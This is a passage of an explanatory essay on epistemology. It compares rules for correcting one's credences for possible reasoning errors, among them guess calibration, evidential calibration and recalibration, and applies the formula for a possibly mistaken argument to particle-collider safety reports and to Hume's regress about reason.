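The simplest rule is *guess calibration*, which Roger White set out, without fully endorsing it, in *On Treating Oneself and Others as Thermometers*. Under this rule, a person who concludes p, whatever her evidence, should give p a credence equal to her prior expected reliability about p. Her reliability is her propensity to reach true conclusions. It is "expected" because she may be unsure of it. If Ana thought the mushrooms were equally likely to leave doctors right 50% or 70% of the time, her expected reliability would be 60%. It is "prior" because she must estimate it without relying on the reasoning in question.

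Anton concluded B, so he should have a credence of 0.6 in B. Ana concluded A, so she should have a credence of 0.6 in A, and therefore 0.4 in B.

White argues that people should trust their own thinking exactly as far as they expect it to be reliable, because that is how they should treat any other process. The rule also stops a doctor from building up an imaginary record of success, which level-splitting would have let Aisha do with her fuel calculations.

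Sliwa and Horowitz object that under guess calibration, what the evidence supports no longer matters. Anton and Ana are equally rational on this view, although only Ana made a mistake. In a second example, a woman who has never before made an error of reasoning misjudges evidence that supports p to degree 0.8, and ends up with a credence of 0.8 in not-p. She had good reason to expect to be right 80% of the time, so her credence is rational under guess calibration.

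### Starting from what the evidence supports

Sliwa and Horowitz propose *evidential calibration* instead. When a person's evidence favours p over not-p, her credence in p should equal the expected reliability of her educated guess that p. An educated guess is the answer she would give if she had to choose, even if she is not confident enough to believe it. The medical evidence favours B, so both doctors should have a credence of 0.6 in B, which means Anton's corrected credence is right and Ana's is wrong.

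The rule requires no correction from people who are certain that they assess their evidence properly. Suppose it rains on 75% of days with a given set of weather readings. A forecaster who is certain that she has interpreted the readings properly should expect her guesses of rain to be right 75% of the time, so her credence in rain should be 0.75.

Someone who follows evidential calibration may still doubt that her credence is rational. Anton has a credence of 0.6 that the evidence favours B, in which case the rational credence in B is 0.6. He has a credence of 0.4 that it favours A, in which case the rational credence in B is 0.4. His best estimate of the rational credence in B is therefore

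0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52

Anton's own credence is 0.6, so he violates Rational Reflection, as Chloe did with the unmarked clock. Unlike Chloe, who was unsure what her evidence was, Anton is unsure only what his evidence supports. Sliwa and Horowitz accept this result and find the mismatch odd but not always irrational. The mismatch does not let Anton invent a record of success.

Another objection is that the rule ignores how strong the evidence is. If Anton's expected reliability is 0.6, the rule gives him a credence of 0.6 in B whether his evidence supports B to degree 0.7 or 0.99. Sliwa and Horowitz reply that strong evidence should not automatically protect a belief from self-doubt, since even a proof does not protect it. Strong evidence also tends to make people more reliable, so it often affects the corrected credence indirectly.

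A more serious problem is that Ana cannot follow the rule. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, her original mistake leaves her unable to tell which dose should get the 0.6. She thinks the evidence favours A, so if she tries to apply evidential calibration, she will give 0.6 to A and believe she has complied. Someone who already knows what the evidence supports can use evidential calibration to identify her mistake, but for Ana herself it works no better than guess calibration.

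### Starting from the degree of confidence

Roush's *Second Guessing* starts from the credence a person already has. In its example, a witness to a murder has a credence of 0.95 that John did it, then learns that psychologists have found confident eyewitnesses to be overconfident. To correct her credence, she needs to know how often people are right when they are as confident as she is.

A *calibration curve* gives this information for every level of confidence. Let P stand for the person's credences and PR for objective probability. Each point on her curve for a claim q has the form

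PR(q | P(q) = x) = y

When she believes q to degree x, the objective probability that q is true is y. She is perfectly calibrated if y always equals x.

Roush derives her rule from the Principal Principle, which David Lewis introduced in 1980. It requires people to match their credences to what they take the objective chances to be:

P(q | the chance of q is y) = y

For example, someone who knows that a bent coin has a 0.7 chance of landing heads, and has no special information about how it will land, should have a credence of 0.7 in heads. Roush extends the principle from chances to other objective probabilities, including those on a calibration curve. Her derivation then runs as follows:

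1. The witness learns that her credence in q is x, and that when it is x, the objective probability of q is y.
2. These two facts suggest that the objective probability of q is y.
3. By the Principal Principle, her credence in q, given that its objective probability is y, should be y.
4. So her credence in q, given the two facts in step 1, should be y.
5. She conditionalizes on those facts, and her new credence in q is y.

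The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemic Self-Doubt* acknowledge a gap at step 2. For example, the chance of rolling a four with a die, given an even number, is 1/3. Someone who learns that the roll was even should therefore have a credence of 1/3 in a four, but the chance of a four before the roll was still 1/6. The philosopher Peter Vranas's version of the principle, which applies to conditional chances, avoids this step. If B is true and the chance of q given B is y, one's credence in q should be y. Taking B to be "my credence in q is x" gives step 4 directly.

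### Working out the correction

Suppose that claims a woman holds at 0.99 are true 80% of the time. Roush's rule, *recalibration*, tells her to lower a credence of 0.99 to 0.80. If she is unsure of the rate, and thinks it equally likely to be 0.80 or 0.95, she should take the average, weighted by her credence in each:

0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.875

The correction can also go upwards. If the claims a person believes with credence 0.60 are true 75% of the time, she is underconfident and should raise her credence in them to 0.75. Roush mentions people whose upbringing has left them less confident than their reliability warrants. At the extreme, someone who knew that her firm beliefs on some subject were always false could reach the truth by denying whatever she was inclined to believe.

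Often a reasoner knows only that something may have gone wrong. Roush (2017), in *Bayesian Re-Calibration*, considers a pilot with a credence of 0.99 that she has enough fuel, who learns that there is an even chance that hypoxia has made that figure unreliable. If it has, she has no idea how far off she is or in which direction, so Roush uses 0.5, the average of all the possibilities:

0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.745

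In the earlier hypoxia case, Aisha's credence fell to about 0.5 because half of all such calculations came out wrong. Roush's pilot has an even chance of being impaired at all. If she treated that as the chance that her calculation was wrong, she would correct twice as far as she should. With a 70% chance of impairment, her credence would fall to about 0.65. If she had started at 0.7 instead of 0.99, an even chance of impairment would lower her credence only to 0.6. A greater chance of impairment moves her credence closer to 0.5, much as statisticians shrink a noisier estimate of an option's value further towards what they expected beforehand.

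Roush presents recalibration as ordinary conditionalization, but this works only if the news is surprising enough. Suppose the woman in the first example has a credence of 0.99 in q. Before the news, let p be her credence that the two facts in step 1 hold, with x = 0.99 and y = 0.80. Given those facts, her credence in q should be 0.80, and otherwise it can be at most 1. Coherence therefore requires

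0.99 ≤ 0.80p + (1 − p)

so p can be at most 0.05. Roush describes a self-doubter as someone at least 50% confident that her credence differs from the objective probability, and says correctly that the probability axioms alone allow this. But the axioms together with step 4 do not allow it when the discrepancy is this large. A woman who already half suspected that she was so overconfident should not have been at 0.99 in the first place. She can still adopt 0.80, but as a repair to incoherent credences and not as a routine update.

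### The three rules compared

Sam's figure does not show how often doctors are right at each level of confidence. If Anton and Ana are equally confident, and doctors with that much confidence are right 60% of the time, recalibration and guess calibration give the same result. Suppose instead that Anton has a credence of 0.95 in B and Ana has a credence of 0.75 in A. Suppose also that half of the affected doctors are as confident as Anton and are right 65% of the time, while the other half are as confident as Ana and are right 55% of the time, which averages to Sam's 60%.

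| Rule | Anton's credence in B | Ana's credence in B |
|---|---|---|
| Guess calibration | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Evidential calibration | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Recalibration, if equally confident | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Recalibration, if Anton is more confident | 0.65 | 0.45 |

Ana can follow Roush's rule without finding her mistake, because it requires her to know only her own credence and how often people like her are right. The medical evidence affects the result only through the confidence it produced. If Ana had been the more confident of the two, she would have ended up with a credence of 0.65 in the wrong dose.

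Sliwa and Horowitz's complaint about guess calibration therefore applies to recalibration too. In her Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Roush replies that this is part of a much older dispute. Some Bayesians hold that rational people must respond to what their evidence objectively supports, while others require only that they respond properly by their own lights. This is fair, but it does not settle who is right about Ana. Her credence is worse than Anton's in one clear sense, but only a rule she can apply from her own position can help her decide what to do next.

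### How well calibrated people are

Psychologists usually measure calibration by asking people questions with two possible answers. Participants choose an answer and state how confident they are in it, from 50% to 100%. The psychologists then compare the stated confidence with the proportion of right answers. On average, people are overconfident when their confidence is high and underconfident when it is low, but Roush notes that the curves vary with the subject matter, the person's profession and the circumstances.

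In *Probabilistic Mental Models* (1991), the psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer, Ulrich Hoffrage and Heinz Kleinbölting investigated how far the results depend on the choice of questions. They gave German students general-knowledge questions like those in earlier experiments. They also asked the students which of two cities had more inhabitants, using pairs from a random sample of large West German cities.

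| Questions | Average confidence | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 66.7% | 52.9% |
| Randomly chosen cities | 70.8% | 71.7% |

The students were overconfident by about 14 percentage points on the first set but very slightly underconfident on the second. Gigerenzer and his colleagues explained the difference by the clues people use. A student might reason, for example, that a city with a team in the top football league is probably the larger one. If that clue is right 80% of the time, her confidence will be about right when someone picks the cities at random, but too high when the person setting the quiz prefers questions with surprising answers.

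These results make it hard to justify a general correction for human overconfidence. A student who subtracted 14 points from her confidence about every pair of cities would have made her credences worse. Her good calibration about cities also doesn't show that she would be a reliable eyewitness.

A well-calibrated person can also be poorly informed. If it rains on 30% of days in a town, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated and almost useless. Critics have often made this point against scoring people by how closely their confidence matches their success. Roush replies that she uses the calibration curve only to correct a credence the person has already formed, and does not judge the correction by whether it improves a calibration score.

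### Choosing a reference class

A person belongs to many groups with different rates of error. Anton is a doctor, a doctor reading this kind of chart, and a doctor reading it after eating the mushrooms. Roush advises using the most specific group whose features Anton has reason to think relevant and for which he has data. For a suspected drug, he should consider how likely he is to have taken it, how many people it affects, how similar he is to them, and whether it impairs the kind of thinking he was doing. But a more specific group provides fewer past cases from which to estimate an error rate.

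The rate may also depend on which conclusion someone has reached. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that estimates of reliability have to take account of base rates, meaning how common each possibility is to begin with. Suppose dose A is right for only 10% of patients, and that an affected doctor has a 60% chance of choosing the right dose whichever it is. Doctors who choose A are then right with probability

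(0.1 × 0.6) / (0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.4) ≈ 0.14

while those who choose B are right with probability 0.93. All the affected doctors together are still right 60% of the time, as Sam said. But Ana's credence in A should now be 0.14, not 0.6, so she should give B a credence of 0.86. She ends up strongly favouring the right dose without discovering her mistake. The 60% figure misled her because it was an average over two very different groups.

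### Setting aside the original evidence

All three rules depend on some form of Independence, the principle under which Aisha could not use her fuel calculation to rule out hypoxia. Without it, Anton could use the medical evidence to argue that the mushrooms had not affected him, and he would have no reason to correct his belief.

It is hard to say exactly what he should set aside. Elga, writing about disagreement, would have people estimate their reliability from circumstances such as how much coffee they have had and whether the problem is likely to trigger a mistake they are prone to make. But some of these circumstances are facts about the reasoning itself. For example, Anton may remember that he converted the patient's weight from pounds to kilograms, a step he often gets backwards. He should take account of that, but not of the fact that his reasoning favoured B. Sliwa and Horowitz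 call formulating a suitable principle "a delicate job" and assume that someone can do it. If nobody can, they say, every account on which such doubts change people's beliefs is in trouble.

Setting the evidence aside seems less wasteful under Roush's rule than under guess calibration. Anton's medical evidence has already produced his credence of 0.95 in B. If he corrected that to 0.65 and then raised it again because the same chart still seemed to support B, he would be counting the chart twice. Guess calibration uses only his conclusion, so it discards whatever he could have learned from his confidence about the strength of the evidence.

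People may also have no independent information about their own reliability. Christensen and the philosopher Katia Vavova distinguish two policies. One requires people to revise a belief unless they have independent reason to trust it, and the other only if they have independent reason to think they are mistaken. The first leads to scepticism, since people can hardly collect evidence about their reliability without relying on memory, perception or reasoning that they have not yet tested.

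Sliwa and Horowitz choose a version of the second policy. They admit that, oddly, evidential calibration then treats someone who knows nothing about her reliability just like someone with abundant evidence that she is perfectly reliable. A reasoner who knows that people in her position often make mistakes does not face this choice, because she has the independent information that the second policy requires.

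### Correcting more than once

Suppose a woman corrects her credence in a claim from 0.99 to 0.80 because only 80% of the claims she holds at 0.99 are true. She then finds that only 65% of the claims she holds at 0.80 are true. She may be inclined to correct again, to 0.65, and then look up her record at 0.65.

Correcting her 0.80 again, to 0.65, would be a mistake, because the 65% rate comes from claims to which she first gave 0.80. She first gave this claim 0.99, and she has already lowered it to 0.80 because claims like that are true 80% of the time.

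Roush therefore allows another correction only when there is new evidence about reliability. For a second correction, that evidence is the person's record on claims she first held at 0.99 and then corrected to 0.80. If only 70% of those turned out to be true, perhaps because she tends to look up the wrong rate, she should lower her confidence to 0.70. Each further correction needs a narrower record, and Roush suspects that most people run out of data after the first correction. She thinks compulsive second-guessers treat each doubt as the same as the last and overlook that it concerns a different process, about which they know almost nothing.

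The opposite order can also lead to double counting. Suppose a tired doctor lowers her credence in a diagnosis from 0.9 to 0.7 to allow for her tiredness. If she then applies an error rate for tired doctors who made no such allowance, she corrects for the same tiredness twice. She needs the error rate for tired doctors who have already made the allowance. If she cannot find it, it would be safer to return to 0.9 and correct that figure once.

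### The plan that is best to adopt

Schoenfield's distinction between the plan that is best if carried out perfectly and the plan that is best to adopt gave Aisha a reason to lower her credence. It also shows how large a correction should be. Suppose a person's conclusions are true with probability r, and she plans to give each of them a credence of c. If error is again the square of the gap between credence and truth, her expected error is

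r(1 − c)² + (1 − r)c²

which is smallest when c = r. Doctors who are right 60% of the time therefore do best by giving their conclusions a credence of 0.6. Their expected error is 0.24, compared with 0.25 if they settle on 0.5 and 0.40 if they remain certain.

This supports recalibration for people who know their calibration curve, because the formula applies separately at each level of confidence. It also supports guess calibration for people who know only their overall rate. It does less for evidential calibration:

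| Plan | Error if carried out perfectly | Error if affected doctors adopt it |
|---|---|---|
| Be certain of the dose the evidence favours | 0 | 0.40 |
| Evidential calibration | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| Guess calibration | 0.24 | 0.24 |

A doctor who could follow evidential calibration perfectly would do better by being certain, since the evidence settles which dose is right. A doctor who cannot will give a credence of 0.6 to whichever dose she thinks the evidence favours, so she will do exactly as well as if she had adopted guess calibration. Christensen notes that Schoenfield has raised difficulties for several such proposals, including Sliwa and Horowitz's. Any advantage of evidential calibration is that it lets us recognize that Anton reasoned better than Ana, since it doesn't make either of them more accurate.

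Someone who plans to correct a belief may still make the correction wrongly. Suppose a doctor sometimes applies the 60% figure backwards and gives her own conclusion a credence of 0.4 instead of 0.6. Her expected error is then 0.28 instead of 0.24. Planning to correct to 0.6 is still better than planning to settle on 0.5, which requires no calculation, if she makes this mistake less than a quarter of the time. If she makes it more often, she should plan to settle on 0.5.

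## The chance that an argument is wrong, and doubt about that estimate

The doctors who heard about the mushrooms had fairly high credences to correct, and even the largest correction reduced their confidence by only about a third. Doubt about an argument makes a much larger proportional difference when the argument puts a probability very close to 0. If a safety report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, but has a one in a thousand chance of resting on a mistake, the chance of a mistake may matter more. That chance is also an estimate, and David Hume argued in 1739 that doubts about such estimates would eventually destroy every belief.

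### A safety report that may be mistaken

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that when experts calculate the probability of a disaster, their figure holds only if their argument is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the claim that the argument is sound. The experts supply P(X | A), but a reader who has to decide what to do needs P(X). The axioms of probability connect the two:

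P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not-A) × P(not-A)

Suppose the report gives a probability of 10⁻⁹. The reader thinks that the argument has a 10⁻³ chance of being unsound, and that if it is unsound, the disaster has a probability of 10⁻³. Then

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 10⁻⁶

Her credence should be about a thousand times the report's figure, and 99.9% of it comes from the second term. If the disaster did happen, a mistake in the report would be a far more likely explanation than a one-in-a-billion accident. An argument that the disaster is impossible would barely lower her credence, since it would only reduce the first term to 0.

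The same doubts hardly affect a moderate probability. If the report's estimate had been 10%, these doubts would have changed it by about a hundredth of a percentage point. The correction is also worth making only when the stakes are high. An extra one-in-a-million chance deserves attention if the outcome is a billion deaths, but not if it is a house fire.

A mistake could also have made the experts' figure too high. Ord and colleagues reply that one in a billion is so close to zero that practically any other value will be higher. Most mistakes may well be harmless, but if 99% of the possible mistakes left the disaster impossible and the other 1% gave it a probability of 0.1, the average probability across these mistakes would still be 10⁻³.

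### How often arguments fail

An argument about risk can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations. An astronomer who wants to know whether an asteroid will hit the Earth might take Newton's mechanics as the theory, build a model from the positions, speeds and masses of the bodies involved, and then calculate. The theory need not be true, as Newton's is not, so long as it is accurate enough for the purpose. If T and M are the claims that the theory and the model are adequate, and C is the claim that the calculations are correct, then

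P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C)

With a 1% chance of failure in each place, the argument has about a 3% chance of being unsound. Ord and colleagues give examples of all three kinds of failure:

- *Theory.* Lord Kelvin calculated from the conduction of heat that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. Nobody yet knew about radioactivity, which also heats the Earth.
- *Model.* The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 expected 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. Fallout killed a man on a Japanese fishing boat.
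- *Calculation.* NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

For the frequency of mistakes, they rely on studies published between 1998 and 2008:

| What researchers counted | Rate |
|---|---|
| Biomedical papers that journals retracted | 0.0063% |
| Papers that journals would retract if all of them faced the scrutiny of the top ones (an estimate) | 0.1% to 1% |
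| Doses of medicine that hospital staff got wrong | about 1% to 2% |
| Statistical results in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* that contained an error | about 11% |
| Spreadsheets in real use that contained an error | about 88% |

None of these rates measures how often a risk estimate rests on a serious mistake. Many of the errors in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* were in rounding or copying and may not have affected the conclusions. Retractions leave out unnoticed flaws, and some are for fraud rather than mistakes. Ord and colleagues assume that risk analysts are more reliable at arithmetic than hospital staff, but not by many orders of magnitude, and suggest a 10⁻³ chance of a mistake in each simple calculation. This is a reasonable guess, but an argument that needs many calculations will go wrong more often.

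### The particle colliders

Ord and colleagues apply the formula to fears that a particle collider might destroy the Earth. One fear concerned strangelets, hypothetical clumps of matter that might convert the atomic nuclei around them into more strange matter until no ordinary matter was left. The usual reassurance is that cosmic rays have always caused similar collisions, many at higher energies, without destroying the Moon or the stars.

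In 1999, Arnon Dar and colleagues turned this reassurance into a number for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory. They estimated how many strangelets cosmic rays would produce in space, how many of these would end up inside new stars, and how often stars explode. They concluded that the risk was below 2 × 10⁻⁹ per year. The argument takes about 30 steps, so even a 10⁻⁴ chance of a mistake in each would give

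P(not-A) = 1 − 0.9999^30 ≈ 0.003

Ord and colleagues say this would easily overshadow the original estimate. They are right if the probability of disaster, given a mistake, is well above 7 in 10 million, at which the two terms are equal.

RHIC had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in the argument that it was safe. Observers can exist only where planets have survived, so we would find that the Earth had survived even in a universe where such disasters were common. Experts had relied on a flawed argument for years, but its conclusion still held, because the corrected estimate of the risk was below 10⁻¹² per year, lower than the original.

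Some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. In 2008, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano answered this fear with three arguments in sequence. Several physical theories imply that such a black hole would evaporate at once. If those theories are wrong, it would probably keep an electric charge, and charged black holes made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth long ago, yet the Earth still exists. If that argument is wrong too, either the black hole would take longer to consume the Earth than the planet will naturally last, or black holes like it would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

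If each argument had a 1% chance of failing, and the failures were independent, the chance of all three failing would be one in a million. But the arguments share authors and much of their physics, so the true chance is probably higher. Giddings and Mangano did not publish a probability of disaster. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano mentioned one below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk, and objects that the chance of such an estimate being wrong is much larger than the estimate itself.

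Ord and colleagues instead worked out how small the second term would have to be for the LHC to be acceptable. Suppose people would tolerate at most 1,000 expected deaths. With 6.5 billion people alive, the second term would have to be below 1,000 divided by 6.5 billion, or about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Even if the safety argument had only a 10⁻⁴ chance of being unsound, the probability of disaster given a mistake would have to be below 0.15%. They thought nobody had justified a figure that low and called for more work on the question. The LHC has since run without destroying anything, but this is little evidence of whether they were right to worry, because we would almost certainly have survived a one-in-a-million risk too.

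### Confidence inside and outside an argument

Alexander (2010), in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, suggests a value for the probability that Ord and colleagues found so hard to estimate. He imagines an election model that gives the incumbent 999,999,999 chances in a billion of winning, and a reader who knows nothing else about the election. Programmers leave fatal bugs in their models more than once in a billion times, and people who publish forecasts swap the candidates by accident more often than that too. If something like this has happened, the reader is back where she would have been without the model, at 50%. Suppose she is 99% confident that the model is sound. Her credence that the incumbent will win should then be

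0.99 × 0.999999999 + 0.01 × 0.5 ≈ 0.995

She might object that a bug could just as easily have made the figure too low. Alexander answers with the example of a man who hallucinates an angel announcing the same odds. Nobody would accept the angel's figure on the grounds that it was as likely to be too low as too high.

If people return to their earlier credence when an argument is flawed, the argument's reliability limits how far it can lower a probability. A safety argument with a 99% chance of being sound can lower the probability of disaster by at most a factor of 100, even if the probability calculated in the argument is 10⁻²⁰. Alexander found people on an internet forum giving probabilities of about this size for a disaster at the Large Hadron Collider, because cosmic rays had done no harm. But Giddings and Mangano had pointed out that a black hole made by cosmic rays might fly straight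 through the Earth, while one made in a collider might not.

Lotteries are different, because someone who knows only that a lottery has a billion players should already have a credence of one in a billion that Bob will win. The organizers may have rigged the draw, but she has no more reason to think they rigged it for Bob than for anyone else. Both terms of the formula therefore use the same probability, and her doubts about the draw don't change her credence. Other mistakes would change it, such as mishearing "million" as "billion", which a commenter on Alexander's post suggests she may have done. If there is a 1% chance of that, her credence should be about 11 in a billion, and most of it comes from the possibility that she misheard.

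Alexander's most extreme example is a creationist who put the probability of a living cell assembling by chance at 1 in 10^4,478,296, and concluded with near certainty that God had made it. The arithmetic may be correct for proteins that come together entirely at random. But the creationist left out the possibility that life began in some other way, to which the calculation doesn't apply.

A proved theorem can also fit this pattern. The proof gives the theorem a probability of 1, so Alexander thinks any remaining doubt should come from the chance of a mistake in the proof. The logician who heard about Jocko's drug would naturally reason this way. But if her probabilities are coherent, the formula gives the theorem a probability of 1 however much she doubts her proof.

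The same difficulty affects the calculations in a risk report. Someone who has heard only the result can coherently doubt that the experts did their sums correctly. But once she can see the working, coherence requires her to be certain whether each sum is right, because that is a question of arithmetic. Ord and colleagues derive their formula from the axioms of probability, but a reader who uses it to allow for arithmetical mistakes in working she can see has already broken those axioms.

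### The probability of disaster if the argument is unsound

The value of P(X | not-A) makes a great difference to the result. If the report says 10⁻⁹ and has a 10⁻³ chance of being unsound, the possible totals include these:

| Probability of disaster if the argument is unsound | Total probability of disaster |
|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻⁹ |
| 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁶ |
| 0.1 | 10⁻⁴ |

One objection is that nobody has a clear basis for choosing a row. Ord and colleagues concede that we have very little idea what the value should be for the LHC. Alexander proposes using whatever credence one had before hearing the argument, but another commenter replies that on strange questions this credence can itself be extreme. A third argues that the physics behind the fear of tiny black holes also implies that they evaporate. If that physics is wrong, this commenter says, the black holes probably don't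 exist at all, so a mistake in the theory would make the disaster less likely.

One way to make progress is to treat the report as John treated his blood test. Let b be the reader's credence in the disaster before she saw the report. Suppose that experts would produce an equally reassuring report with probability f if the danger were real and with probability g if it were not. For small b, conditionalizing on the report gives her a credence of about

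b × f / g

If b is 10⁻³, f is 10⁻³ and g is close to 1, the result is 10⁻⁶, as before. If f were 0.1 because the experts badly wanted to reassure people, the result would be 10⁻⁴. She still has to estimate b, which is hard for a disaster that has never happened. But she can look for evidence about f, for example by checking how often experts have given false reassurance.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) addresses a similar objection to estimates of the risk from AI, which it compares with the engineers' warnings before the *Challenger* disaster. It replies that probabilities in risk management are often imprecise and contested, and that people must work with them whenever doing nothing is one of the options. This is a good answer to someone who refuses to give any number. It doesn't justify a particular number, but a decision may not need one. The collider calculation required only knowing whether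 P(X | not-A) was below 0.15%, which is easier than estimating its value.

Another worry is that the formula would prohibit everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that holding on to the pencil seems just as likely to do so, so the two risks cancel out. This answer works only when people have no idea how the disaster could happen. Physicists could describe how switching on the LHC might cause a disaster, but nobody had described a similar danger in leaving it off.

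Doubt about human reliability can also go too far. Yudkowsky's test of a person's confidence was whether she could make a great many similar statements and get almost none wrong. *Advancing Certainty*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that making a million statements, one every ten seconds, would take months without food or sleep. She would make mistakes from exhaustion, but we could learn little from those mistakes about how likely any one claim was to be false. A commenter adds that, by this test, someone who could not say "I will not win the lottery" a million times without a mistake would have a reason to buy a ticket, even though her slips of the tongue do not improve her chances of winning. The commenter suggests that people who make mistakes may need upper and lower bounds on their probabilities instead of single numbers.

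### Hume's regress

Ord and colleagues accept that their own paper may be wrong. Suppose there is a 90% chance that it is, and that readers should then take safety reports at face value. In the example, the probability of disaster would be

0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 10⁻⁷

which is still 100 times the report's figure. With a 99% chance that the paper is wrong, it would be only about 11 times the report's figure. But each of these percentages is another estimate that may be wrong, so it seems that a careful reader should correct for that as well, and then for possible mistakes in that correction.

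Hume made this worry into a general argument in *A Treatise of Human Nature*, in the section "Of scepticism with regard to reason". He begins with long sums, like the one in twenty steps, and argues that even their results are only probable. Every probable belief carries some doubt about its subject. Because our faculties are weak, we must add a second doubt about whether we judged well. We may also have misjudged how weak our faculties are, so we must add a third doubt, then a fourth about the third, and so on without end. Hume thought each doubt weakens the original belief, and that "No finite object can subsist under a decrease repeated in infinitum." In his view, people keep their beliefs only because nature makes it impossible for them not to.

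Roush, Allen and Herbert (2012) point out in *Skepticism about Reasoning* that Hume does not explain why a doubt about an earlier doubt should affect confidence in the original belief at all, how large the effect should be, or why it should always lower that confidence.

### What repeated corrections do to a belief

The effect of endless corrections depends on their size and on what happens when a judgement turns out to be wrong. Suppose someone starts with a credence of 0.9 in X.

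| Correction at each step | After 10 steps | After 100 steps | In the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply by 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Reduce by 10%, then 5%, then 2.5% and so on | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Allow a 1% chance of having to return to a base rate of 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.5 |

Only the first row gives Hume's result. In the second row, the remaining share of the original belief is

0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × … ≈ 0.81

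so she keeps about 81% of her confidence, however long she continues. The reductions add up to 20%, and together they can't remove more than that. Roush and colleagues note that mathematicians already knew in Hume's time that an endless series of decreases can stop short of zero. Hume may not have known this, but they think it just as likely that he was assuming that every decrease was the same size. He gave no reason for such an assumption. Shrinking doubts do not always save a belief either. Reductions of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on leave 1/2, then 1/3, then 1/4 of it, and eventually nothing, because their sum has no limit.

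The third row uses Alexander's idea that someone whose argument fails should go back to the credence she would have had without it. If that base rate is b and her starting credence is c, then after n corrections she has

b + 0.99ⁿ × (c − b)

which approaches b. If the base rate were 0.95, her credence would rise from 0.9 towards 0.95. In either case she loses what she learned from her argument, but she does not lose everything else she knows about the subject.

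The first row is also a strange way to represent doubt. To multiply by 0.99 at every step, she must assume that X is certainly false whenever one of her judgements is wrong. As her credence in X falls to 0, she becomes certain that X is false. If she reduces her credence in not-X in the same way, the two credences no longer sum to 1, and she eventually rejects both X and its negation.

The probability that X is true and that all her judgements about her own reasoning are correct does fall at every step. Roush and colleagues suggest that this could explain why Hume thought that logic required the probability of X itself to decline. Adding uncertain claims to a list makes it less likely that all of them are true, but it does not make the first one less likely.

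A widening range better represents a loss of opinion. Suppose someone is 95% confident that the objective probability of X lies between 0.80 and 0.85. If each further doubt widens the range by the same fixed amount at each end, she will eventually be confident only that the probability lies between 0 and 1. This seems closer to an extinction of belief than certainty that X is false would be. But the range need not grow that far. If the doubts widen it by 0.02 at each end, then by 0.01, then by 0.005 and so on, it will stay between 0.76 and 0.89. She might also find that she had been too cautious and should narrow the range.

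### Doubts that are new and doubts already counted

Roush and colleagues describe a second doubt with the same kind of formula that Ord and colleagues use for safety reports. Let R be the claim that someone reasoned well in arriving at her credence in X. Suppose her credence was 0.9, she thinks it should be 0.6 if she reasoned badly, and she is 80% confident that she reasoned well. Her new credence is

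0.9 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.84

In their other example, the person starts with a credence of 0.8 and is 70% confident that she reasoned well, but thinks that if she didn't, she was too cautious and should have been at 0.95. Doubting her reasoning then raises her credence to about 0.85. Whether doubt lowers or raises her credence depends on what she knows about the mistakes she tends to make, which she cannot learn from logic alone.

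The third doubt concerns the 80%. Hume's endless decline seems to be supported by a natural principle, that doubting a conclusion should make people less sure of it. The second doubt led to the conclusion that she should be less confident of X, so under this principle the third doubt should restore some of her confidence. The philosopher John Vickers interpreted Hume's argument in this way, although Hume says that every doubt weakens the belief.

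Later doubts in this example also have a limited effect. They can change how confident she is that she reasoned well, but her credence in X remains an average of 0.9 and 0.6, so it stays between them. Roush and colleagues say that any sequence of rises and falls is possible, including Hume's. This concedes too much to Hume if the 0.9 and the 0.6 stay fixed. She would need some further reason to change one of those figures before her credence could fall below 0.6.

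Many later doubts also repeat something she has already taken into account. Suppose the woman with the column of figures doesn't know how often her totals are wrong, and thinks the rate is equally likely to be 10% or 26%. Her credence in her total should be

0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.74 = 0.82

The 18% chance of error is only an estimate, but she averaged over the possible rates to get it, so doubt about the estimate gives her no reason to lower her credence again. If she discovers that the rates came from a colleague's records and not her own, she has new evidence and should make another estimate, which may be higher or lower than the first. She needs new evidence for each change, as with repeated corrections from a calibration curve.

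If someone is 90% sure that she should be 90% sure of X, her overall confidence in X also depends on how sure she should be if the second figure is wrong. If she should be 50% sure in that case, the answer is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.86. Multiplying the two figures to get 0.81 is a mistake because it assumes that X is false whenever the second figure is wrong. If her original 90% already allowed for her possibly having misjudged the evidence, she should leave it at 0.90.

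The standard reply to Hume used to be that repeated reflection need not lower a probability, but several philosophers have recently defended him against it. Millican (2018), in *Hume's Pivotal Argument, and His Supposed Obligation of Reason*, raises the more basic objection that reason does not oblige us to keep repeating the reflection. This seems right where someone has a record of how often her final answers were correct. If she has checked 1,000 of her totals against the true ones and found 820 correct, the other 180 include mistakes of every kind, even those she made while checking her own work, so she does not need a separate doubt for each level of reflection.

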